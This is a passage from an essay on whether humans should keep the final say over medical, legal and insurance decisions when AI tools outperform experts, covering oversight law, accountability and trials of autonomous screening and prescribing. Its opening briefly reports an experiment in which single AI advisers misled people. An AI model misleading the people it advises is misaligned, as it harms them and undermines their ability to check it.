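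The study is indirect evidence about oversight, because policy opinions have no reference standard and only one side was trying to persuade. A hospital could limit the length of a helper's messages, as the debate experiments did, but that would not be enough by itself. The single advisers in the science-fiction experiment also had a word limit and still misled people. An opponent that can attack false claims probably gives better protection, as long as the doctor can check who is right.

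### Conclusions with no reasons to debate

All of these methods need something a person can check along the way, and a statistical pattern may not provide it. Khan and colleagues note that stronger models may have knowledge they can't easily cite and that no tool can easily verify. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) reported an extreme case in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*. Given photographs of a man's retina and a woman's, their network could tell which was which about 97% of the time, although eye doctors knew of no way to do this. If two language models debated whether a photograph came from a man, neither could point to a feature the judge would recognise as decisive, so she would have to go by how convincing they sounded.

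A debate between two AI models could help a doctor decide whether a prediction tool's track record applies to her patient. Suppose the tool gives a patient on dialysis an 80% chance of dying within a year. One model might argue that the tool's developers tested it on similar patients. The other might reply that they excluded people on dialysis, and cite the page of the validation report that lists this exclusion. The doctor can check that page without knowing why the tool arrived at 80%.

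Decomposition can also reveal a wrong input, such as an outdated blood test or a result in the wrong units. An AI critic can search the patient's notes for evidence the tool never received. But if the inputs are correct, the patient resembles those in the validation study and the tool is still wrong, an AI helper may have no flaw to point out. The doctor would then need a further test, and there may be no test that can check a forecast of death within a year.

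## Reasons for a human decision that do not depend on accuracy

A doctor may accept a tool's forecast that a dialysis patient has an 80% chance of dying within a year, but she and the patient still have to decide whether he should continue dialysis. A more accurate forecast would not make that decision for them. Premise 5 of the argument against human checking is that a final arbiter's only purpose is to be accurate. If that is false, people could have good reasons to want a human to decide, even one who is right less often than the machine.

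### The same prediction and two different choices

Predicting what will probably happen, such as whether a tumour will grow, is different from deciding what to do, such as whether to operate. Andrew Parsons, a doctor at the University of Virginia who studies how physicians choose treatments, illustrates the difference in an article republished by NDTV. Marcus and Tomás are both 68, and each has a slow-growing tumour confined to the prostate. They can have surgery or radiation now, which may cause incontinence and sexual problems, or they can have regular tests and treat the tumour only if it grows. Marcus chooses treatment because he cannot bear to leave a cancer in his body, while Tomás chooses monitoring because he once watched a friend come out of radiation diminished.

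In Parsons's version, Tomás also has advanced heart failure, which threatens him more than the tumour does. The two men therefore differ in their medical facts as well as their values, and a machine could take the heart failure into account. But even if Tomás had a healthy heart and every prediction about the two men were the same, they could still reasonably choose differently.

The British ProtecT trial gives rough numbers for this choice. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reports on 1,643 men randomly assigned to one of the three options. About 3% died of prostate cancer, with no clear difference between the groups. The cancer spread in 9.4% of the men assigned to monitoring and 4.7% of those assigned to surgery. A companion paper reports that 18% to 24% of the surgery group needed pads for leaking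 urine between the seventh and twelfth years, compared with 9% to 11% of the monitoring group.

So for every 100 men, surgery prevents the cancer from spreading in about 5 and leaves about 11 more with leakage. If nothing else mattered, a man should choose surgery when he thinks a spreading cancer is more than about 2.2 times as bad as years of leakage (11/5 = 2.2). A better machine could give Marcus more accurate figures than these averages, but it couldn't discover from his scans what his ratio ought to be, and no biopsy or panel verdict could serve as a reference standard for that.

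Parsons and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School argue this point more generally in a 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that choosing a patient's treatment, tests and follow-up has no single "correct" answer, because patients have different goals and often differ from the people in clinical trials.

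Premise 5 is therefore false for decisions like this one. But the values that matter are the patient's, so this does not yet show that the doctor should decide. A doctor who dislikes surgery has no more right than a machine to impose her preference on Marcus.

Some disagreements that seem to be about facts are also about values. Pozzi and colleagues criticise three standard ways of handling a disagreement between a clinician and an AI: deferring to the AI, overruling it, or asking another doctor. They think people first need to work out what kind of disagreement it is. In a case from Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, a doctor thinks a 68-year-old man has a stomach problem and wants to send him home, while the AI flags a probable heart condition and recommends admission.

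A doctor and an AI tool might disagree about admitting a patient because they estimate the chance of a heart condition differently, in which case their track records matter. But suppose both put the chance at 5%, and that the doctor admits patients above 10% while the developers set the tool to recommend admission above 2%. The tool would recommend admission and the doctor would decide against it, though neither is mistaken about the patient's risk. A second doctor could agree with the 5% estimate without settling the dispute.

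Patients disagree about such thresholds too. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, a randomised online experiment, people who generally want more medical care agreed with radiologists who recommended more testing than an AI did, while people who generally want less care strongly disagreed with them.

### Telling the machine what matters

A defender of premise 5 can reply that Marcus could tell the machine his ratio and let it work out the rest. Existing tools often don't allow this. According to *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, most algorithms recommend whichever treatment maximises life expectancy, although a patient may care more about avoiding pain. But developers could change that by asking each patient about his priorities, and a machine would probably apply them more consistently than a tired doctor.

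The reply works when people know what they want, but often they find out only when they have to choose. At 60, Marcus might have written on a form that he would accept monitoring, and at 68 he might find that he cannot sleep. Or he might have demanded surgery on the form because he believed that most tumours like his are fatal, and the form would have recorded his mistake as a preference. A doctor who asked why he was so frightened could tell him about the 3%, and he might change his mind.

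A form also covers only the considerations its designers thought of, and they probably would not have thought of Tomás's friend. *Why care resists coding* argues more broadly that medical AI treats a patient's history as data points and loses the story that gives them meaning. This objection is weaker against a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions than against a form or a scoring tool.

Software might even predict a patient's choice better than the people close to him. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, pooled 16 studies and found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time. If software did better, doctors would have good reason to consult it about an unconscious patient. But Marcus is awake, so doctors need his consent to operate even if software gives a 95% probability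 that he will choose surgery.

Patients' stated values also cannot settle conflicts between patients. If two people need the last intensive-care bed, both may have stated that survival matters most to them. The hospital still has to decide whose claim is stronger. If a machine applies a rule to decide this, someone had to choose the rule. Stating values in advance therefore moves some human decisions from the bedside to the people over the loop, who choose the rules.

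### Someone who answers for the outcome

Parsons and Rodman think the clinician's lasting role is accountability, which they define as owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision. They say this ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. According to UVA Research News, they argue that someone who must answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". A doctor who expects to see the patient again also considers which choice would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

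Having a stake changes how people decide, but not always for the better. The bail judges Albright studied may have followed lenient recommendations partly because these protected them from blame, and a doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan the patient does not need. If personal stakes improve decisions, patients should have better results. This part of the argument is therefore about the quality of decisions, and evidence could refute it.

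The other part is moral: a patient harmed by a decision deserves someone who will explain what happened, accept responsibility and try to put it right. A chatbot can write an apology, but it has no job or licence to lose and cannot compensate anyone. This seems a good reason to have an accountable human, but that person need not have approved the individual decision. A hospital's medical director could answer for a head-scan tool that she chose, tested and could withdraw, much as a laboratory director answers for blood results from a machine.

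English negligence law also distinguishes between being answerable for a decision and having been right. Under the *Bolam* test (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must be logically defensible. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) argues that a doctor does not breach her duty merely by declining to follow a machine that is more accurate on average.

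She argues that doctors have a duty to follow the machine only if regulators have approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has endorsed it, the patient falls within its intended use, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made its recommendation. A doctor who then departs from the recommendation must explain why using evidence, not just unease.

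A less accurate doctor can meet this standard, since it requires only that her conduct be reasonable. But the requirement that she understand the recommendation offers less protection than it appears to, because the methods Berz suggests for meeting it, highlighted image regions and simplified models, can both misdescribe the system. A doctor might then be legally required to follow a recommendation partly because of a misleading explanation.

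### The right to contest a decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq finds such cases troubling but still rejects a general right to a human decision.

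Huq starts by asking what a right to a human decision could mean. People design and train every machine, so they are always involved to some extent. The right therefore has content only if a person has to step in after the machine has classified someone. Huq then argues that such review has drawbacks that its supporters ignore. It uses money and time that could help other people, and the reviewer can add errors. It also depends on which individuals happen to complain.

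KFF, an American health policy research organisation, found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that people with insurance from HealthCare.gov appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims. If patients whose claims were wrongly denied appeal about as rarely as others, a right to appeal leaves nearly all the errors uncorrected, and auditing a random sample of denials would reveal far more about those errors.

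Huq also doubts that a human hearing is more dignified. A welfare applicant may have to expose her failings to an official she does not know, who has a few minutes for her and may dislike her, while a machine does not judge her in that way. The official's reasoning may be as opaque to her as the machine's. Huq suspects that the wish for a human reviewer may be little more than an "aesthetic preference", which later generations might not share. He tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead, meaning a decision by a tool that uses sound data and meets proper standards.

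That would have helped Taylor if it led the agency to correct its records. But even a tool that is right 99% of the time is wrong about one person in a hundred, and that person needs a way to present facts that the database lacks. Another machine might be able to check those facts in a simple mix-up. It is harder to see how a machine should respond to someone who accepts all the facts but argues that the rule should not apply to her, and someone has to have the authority to make an exception in such a case.

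Huq accepts part of this, since he thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component. In 2020 that claim was largely about what machines could do. Language models can now discuss ethical questions fluently, so the claim needs to be based on who is entitled to decide.

Patients want reasons even when they have nothing to contest. Kerasidou and Kerasidou, following the philosopher Dylan Popowicz, say that a doctor uses medicine's scientific method to help a patient see what counts as a good reason to accept a treatment. Because that method looks for causes and machine learning finds correlations, they conclude that medical AI is not an *epistemic authority*, a source whose superior position entitles it to tell others what to believe.

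Alex John London objects that doctors prescribe lithium, as they once did aspirin, without knowing why it works. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine tries to close such gaps, for example with randomised trials. But researchers can also run a randomised trial of an AI tool to learn whether using it helps patients. The argument identifies something a patient loses if all anyone can tell him is that the machine is usually right, but it does not give his doctor a reason to overrule the machine.

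### Legitimate use of state power

Unlike Marcus, who can refuse surgery, a defendant cannot refuse jail. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. One argument for this limit is that the state's authority may depend on treating people as citizens who take part in decisions about them. Huq finds this argument unconvincing, but he admits in a footnote that he cannot fully answer it because he offers no complete theory of what makes a state legitimate.

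States already impose some penalties with little or no individual judgment, such as automatic fines for speeding. People mostly accept these because a legislature passed a rule that anyone can read. A legislature could approve a bail algorithm too, but legislators could not read the weights and would not really know what rule they had passed. That is a serious objection to using the algorithm to jail people, and it still applies if a judge signs the order without knowing the rule either.

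Human officials can also limit power because they are slow, expensive and able to refuse. Huq gives the example of armed drones, where keeping a person involved might prevent a rapid increase in their use. He adds that human discretion can let the law develop in ways its drafters did not specify. He thinks these are benefits to society that other institutions might also provide, so they are a poor basis for an individual right. That seems correct, but a country that removed its judges before building those other institutions would lose the protection in the meantime.

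Having officials in the process does not guarantee any of this. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. But targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions.

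### Blame without control

An institution that keeps a human decision-maker for the sake of accountability may just end up with someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

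Suppose a head-scan tool clears a patient because of a fault that doesn't show on the screen, and the radiologist has thirty seconds to confirm the result. If the patient dies, the family may hold the radiologist responsible because she signed the report, although the developer caused the fault and the hospital set the pace. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors* describes a similar warning from researchers, who say doctors face a "no-win" situation when they carry full responsibility for tools they may not understand.

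Responsibility is seldom clear-cut in real cases. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, and they also faulted Uber for doing too little to keep her attentive. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not Uber. She would probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road, so she deserved some blame. But Uber had given her the dull job of monitoring a machine that usually drove well, which people are known to do badly.

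Ben Green (2022) adds a political objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies can make things worse, because a government can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who supervises it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan.

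The EDPS agrees that oversight is no excuse for deploying a defective system. It lists twelve flawed assumptions, including the belief that human oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. The providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many of them lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system.

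Green's argument is strongest against bad algorithms. If a tool is more accurate than the experts, oversight is not needed to hide the tool's faults, and the other purposes of oversight may still justify a human role. But an agency would have to say which purpose the overseer serves, because someone who hears appeals needs different powers from someone who looks for errors.

### What the GDPR counts as human involvement

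Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The limits are tighter for decisions that use health data.

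European regulators said in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's highest court went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

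A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can have the necessary authority and competence. She can consider all the relevant data when it is a head scan, but not when a score combines thousands of records that nobody could read in the time available. Huq notes that the GDPR leaves open whether a meaningful review must reconsider the decision itself or only check that the procedure was correct. A less accurate person is much better suited to the second task than to the first, since she can notice that a file contains someone else's conviction without being good at predicting crime.

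Regulators also can't identify a token reviewer by how often she agrees with the machine. In the earlier head-scan example, a radiologist who overruled the tool only when the patient had moved would follow it on 970 of 1,000 scans and still improve its results. Another radiologist could accept as many results without looking at the scans. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to know whether each radiologist's 30 overrides were right.

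### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a separate rule for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and tools for hiring, credit and policing. Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The purpose, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under paragraph 3, the safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Developers build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do.

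| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Whether someone less accurate than the machine could do it |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Partly: she can learn its known limits, but may miss a new fault |
| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Yes, though awareness may not prevent it |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Yes, if she knows what the output means and how reliable it is |
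| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Yes, whether or not her overrides are right |
| 4(e) | Interrupt the system safely | Yes, if the control works and she has time |

Detecting anomalies is the hardest of these, as the heart-sounds experiment showed. Clause 4(d) is the easiest to satisfy on paper. A radiologist who overruled a more accurate tool in every disagreement would be using the power the clause gives her.

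Formal power to change a system's result may not be enough. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three groups between 2014 and 2019 to determine how much help they would get. Advisers could change the result, but they were overworked and poorly trained, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. Article 26 of the AI Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

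Paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 14 that requires people to confirm individual results. If a system identifies someone remotely, for example from a street camera, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

Two people can be a useful check even when both make mistakes. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that officers accepted 14% of photos that showed the wrong person. If two officers made such errors independently, both would accept the wrong photo only about 2% of the time (0.14² ≈ 0.02). The real figure would be higher because the same lookalikes would fool both officers.

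None of these duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A head-scan tool that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device would fall under the 2028 date.

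### Insurance denials in California

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, is narrower and stricter. It prohibits health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make those decisions, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

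The clinician has to be competent in the relevant area of medicine, but she doesn't have to be more accurate than the software. The rule also limits the harm she can do, since an insurer can let software approve claims and send her only the ones it would deny. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 denials and is right about 950 of them. She reverses 40 of the 50 wrong denials, but also 100 of the correct ones. The number of correct decisions falls from 950 to 890.

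If only accuracy mattered, the insurer should remove her. But 40 patients receive care they need, and the main cost is that the insurer pays for 100 unnecessary treatments, some of which could do harm. A legislature can reasonably consider this a good exchange, and no measurement of the software's accuracy could prove it wrong.

Human review of an insurance claim is meaningful only if the clinician actually reads the file. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months using a simple matching program, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. California's law requires a real review but sets no minimum time, so its effect depends heavily on whether regulators check how clinicians reach their decisions.

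## Whether experts are being displaced

California forbids insurers to let software deny care on its own, but in some other parts of medicine a machine may already decide without a clinician reviewing the case. The argument against human checking ends with a forecast that experts will lose the final say. They could lose it and still keep their jobs. When laboratories bought machines that count blood cells, technicians stopped doing most of the counting but kept working there. The number of working radiologists is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions machines make alone.

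### A forecast for 2030

Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, published the boldest version of this forecast in *JAMA* in August 2026. His co-authors were Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow, Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, and Khosla's son Neal. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, claims that language models already rival or outperform doctors at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant facts from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.

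They also claim that AI alone will do better than doctors who use AI, so people who stay in or on the loop to correct its errors will probably make care worse. This amounts to premises 1 and 4 of the argument. They don't need premise 3, because they rely on experiments in which human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone, whatever the reason.

Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports a forecast that superior autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030. The forecast is about capability, and hospitals may or may not allow AI to do this work. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes Emanuel as saying that regulation, liability and payment all need sorting out before AI spreads widely, and that currently "none of them are set up".

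The evidence on the five tasks in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) looks impressive at first. The essay reports that physicians who judged 159 simulated consultations rated Google's AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaints in 97% of them, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians and used cheaper tests, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

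One of the few trials with real patients tested a voice assistant that adjusted insulin doses. Patients who used it reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days with ordinary care, but the trial had only 32 participants. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. The cardiologist Eric Topol, whom Southwick also quotes, says the case for AI outperforming doctors in real practice therefore "remains unproven".

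The claim that people make a better AI worse also has a weakness. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay covers studies published since January 2024 and dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet its main evidence for the claim is the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. If systems from that period are too old to show how well AI performs alone, it is hard to see why studies of them should settle how well people work with current AI.

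The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. This does not mean the physicians made the AI's results worse. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* describes what appears to be the same review and adds that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians without it.

Emanuel's explanation is that doctors who correct a very accurate machine mostly introduce errors. Suppose a machine gets 999 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, a doctor gets 950 right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 51 times, and the doctor will be right in about one of those disagreements. Only very strong evidence, such as another patient's name on the scan, could justify an override. But this calculation depends on the machine being right 99.9% of the time, and no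 machine in the essay comes close to that accuracy on diagnosis.

Two of the authors would profit if the forecast came true. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a partner at a venture firm with healthcare investments, and that *JAMA*'s press release described the essay as a "peer-reviewed study" although it is an opinion piece. These interests are a good reason to check the choice of studies, but they don't make the claims false. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who often criticises weak medical evidence, considers the central claim "absolutely possible".

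Curai itself still keeps doctors involved. Its medical team handles prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. In a follow-up essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Khosla says such supervised care may be perfectly good, but wants experiments that put AI in control.

### What the critics deny

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that performing tasks better does not necessarily mean providing better care. Hospitals have spent decades measuring processes, such as whether a doctor followed a guideline, because they are easier to measure than outcomes, such as whether the patient recovered. Some of those processes turned out to have little effect on patients. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI adviser improved the diagnoses and treatment plans that clinicians wrote down but did not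 reduce treatment failures.

He disputes premise 1, or at least the version the essay's argument depends on. The machine may well be more accurate on the tasks in the studies without being better for patients. The Kenyan trial is only indirect evidence for this, though, because clinicians still made the decisions. Emanuel could reply that the clinicians failed to use good advice, and the trial cannot show whether the AI would have done better alone.

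The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, mostly rejects premise 5, that a final arbiter's only purpose is accuracy. Its chief executive, John Whyte, wrote that Emanuel "may be right about the tasks", but that medicine is not a collection of tasks. In a framework, the AMA likewise accepts that individual tasks will change but says that physicians' responsibilities will stay much the same. Whyte also told Axios that few people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He may be right, but that preference could change if patients treated by machines survived more often. The AMA also has an interest in the outcome, since it represents the doctors whose work is at stake.

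Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, concedes the most. In a passage reprinted in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when it gets a "curated set of facts", and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He doubts premise 1 when patients have to supply the facts themselves and don't know which ones matter. He cites an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which language models given the full text of written cases identified a relevant condition in about 95% of them. Members of the public who described the same cases to the models identified one in fewer than 35%.

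Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that these people were go-betweens for an imaginary patient. Someone who really had the worst headache of her life would say so, whereas a participant reading about it might report a "bad headache". The criticism is fair, but a frightened or confused patient can also leave out something important.

Their better evidence comes from a study of 461 real online visits, in which an AI questioned the patient and then made recommendations to the doctor. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77% of visits and the doctors' final ones in 67%. However, the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the researchers could not tell whether the doctors had read the AI's advice. The visits also involved a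 limited range of common complaints, though the study does show that an AI can gather usable facts from real patients with complaints like these.

Wachter now expects AI to learn to make sense of messy cases, so his remaining objection is to premise 5. He compares doctors to doormen. Automatic doors were supposed to replace doormen, but expensive apartment buildings still employ them because they also accept parcels and listen to residents. Doctors also do more than diagnose, such as explaining a bad prognosis and helping a patient choose. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. That is a good reply if the doctor must also approve each diagnosis, but a hospital could let the machine diagnose and have the doctor talk to the patient. Wachter's argument supports keeping doctors but doesn't show that they should make the final decision on a diagnosis.

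### Machines that decide alone

Machines are used in more varied ways than this dispute suggests, and displacement takes a different form in each. A machine can decide alone, clear the easy cases and refer the rest, replace one of two human readers, or advise an expert who decides.

The clearest example of a machine deciding alone is in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or calls for another screening in a year. No clinician needs to interpret the photographs. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the software on 900 people at ten primary care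 sites. The software detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

The software often examines patients who would otherwise go unexamined, and they would not benefit from a specialist's skill even if specialists read photographs more accurately. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Increases Screening and Follow-Up for Diabetic Retinopathy in Youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to have the AI examination during a clinic visit or to receive a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an examination, compared with 22% in the second.

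The FDA has since authorised competing systems, but clinics have been slow to use them. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices*, found only about 15,000 American insurance claims for this kind of screening between 2018 and mid-2023, though tens of millions of Americans have diabetes. AI had been permitted to replace experts' judgment in this screening for five years, but had rarely done so.

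### Machines that clear the easy cases

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports on chest X-rays it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. It received European certification in 2022 to do this without a radiologist's approval. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested it on 1,529 X-rays from Danish hospitals, using the judgment of chest radiologists as the reference standard. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99.1%, whereas the radiologists who wrote the original reports had identified about 72%.

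But the software could have taken over only 7.8% of the work. It recognised 120 of the 429 normal X-rays as normal and would have sent the other 309 to a radiologist. It also cleared ten abnormal X-rays, so about one in thirteen of its all-clears was wrong, although only one of the ten showed a critical finding. In a clinic whose patients are mostly healthy, it would save more work and a smaller share of its all-clears would be wrong. The study was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the software.

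Utah is applying a similar arrangement to prescriptions. In January 2026 Politico reported that the state had let a start-up called Doctronic use an AI system to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes those with a high risk of abuse. The system passes doubtful cases to a doctor. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system issues renewals in that class on its own. Even if all 250 are correct, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% under the 3/n rule.

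Doctronic told the state that its AI had agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. None of these cases were renewals, and agreement with a doctor is a weak standard for a system meant to replace one. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that no AI system had prescribed independently before, and asks whether existing law allows it. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* adds that medicine is poorly prepared for such systems because its tools have relied on a person to check the output. In August 2026, Axios still described autonomous care in Utah as "poised" to take off.

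### Machines that replace a second reader

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could make most of the second readings unnecessary. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the usual two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

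*Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the MASAI Trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening with Standard Double Reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, adding interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. These matter most for safety because they include the tumours that screening missed.

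| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. It also had 12% fewer interval cancers, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse, and it did, but it could not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have harmed the women who had them.

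The MASAI trial is good evidence that hospitals can screen mammograms with far less of radiologists' time, but it doesn't support removing radiologists. At least one radiologist read each mammogram, and the trial had no group in which AI decided alone, so it cannot show whether adding radiologists makes results better or worse than AI alone.

Another Swedish study comes closer to answering that question. In *Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Screening Mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI read mammograms from 55,581 women. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist and the AI found 261, and the AI alone found 246. Whenever any of these readers flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it before deciding whether to recall the woman. Two readers can flag more mammograms than one, so part of the lead that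 the radiologist and AI together had over the AI alone is to be expected. Still, the radiologist caught some cancers that the AI missed.

Britain has been more cautious. In 2025 its government announced EDITH, a trial involving almost 700,000 women, to test whether AI can safely do the work of one of the two readers in its national breast screening programme.

### Machines that advise

Most medical AI still leaves the decision to a doctor. In a March 2026 AMA survey that Southwick cites, 81% of American doctors said they used AI at work, often for writing notes and finding research. According to EMARKETER, only 17% use it to help with diagnosis. The Kenyan trial used this arrangement, and its result suggests that better advice may not lead to healthier patients.

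Some systems act alone within limits a doctor sets. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. According to Hindustan Times, clinicians choose the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. Doctors no longer approve each dose, but they still decide how low each patient's blood sugar may safely go.

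### Licensing the machine instead of checking each case

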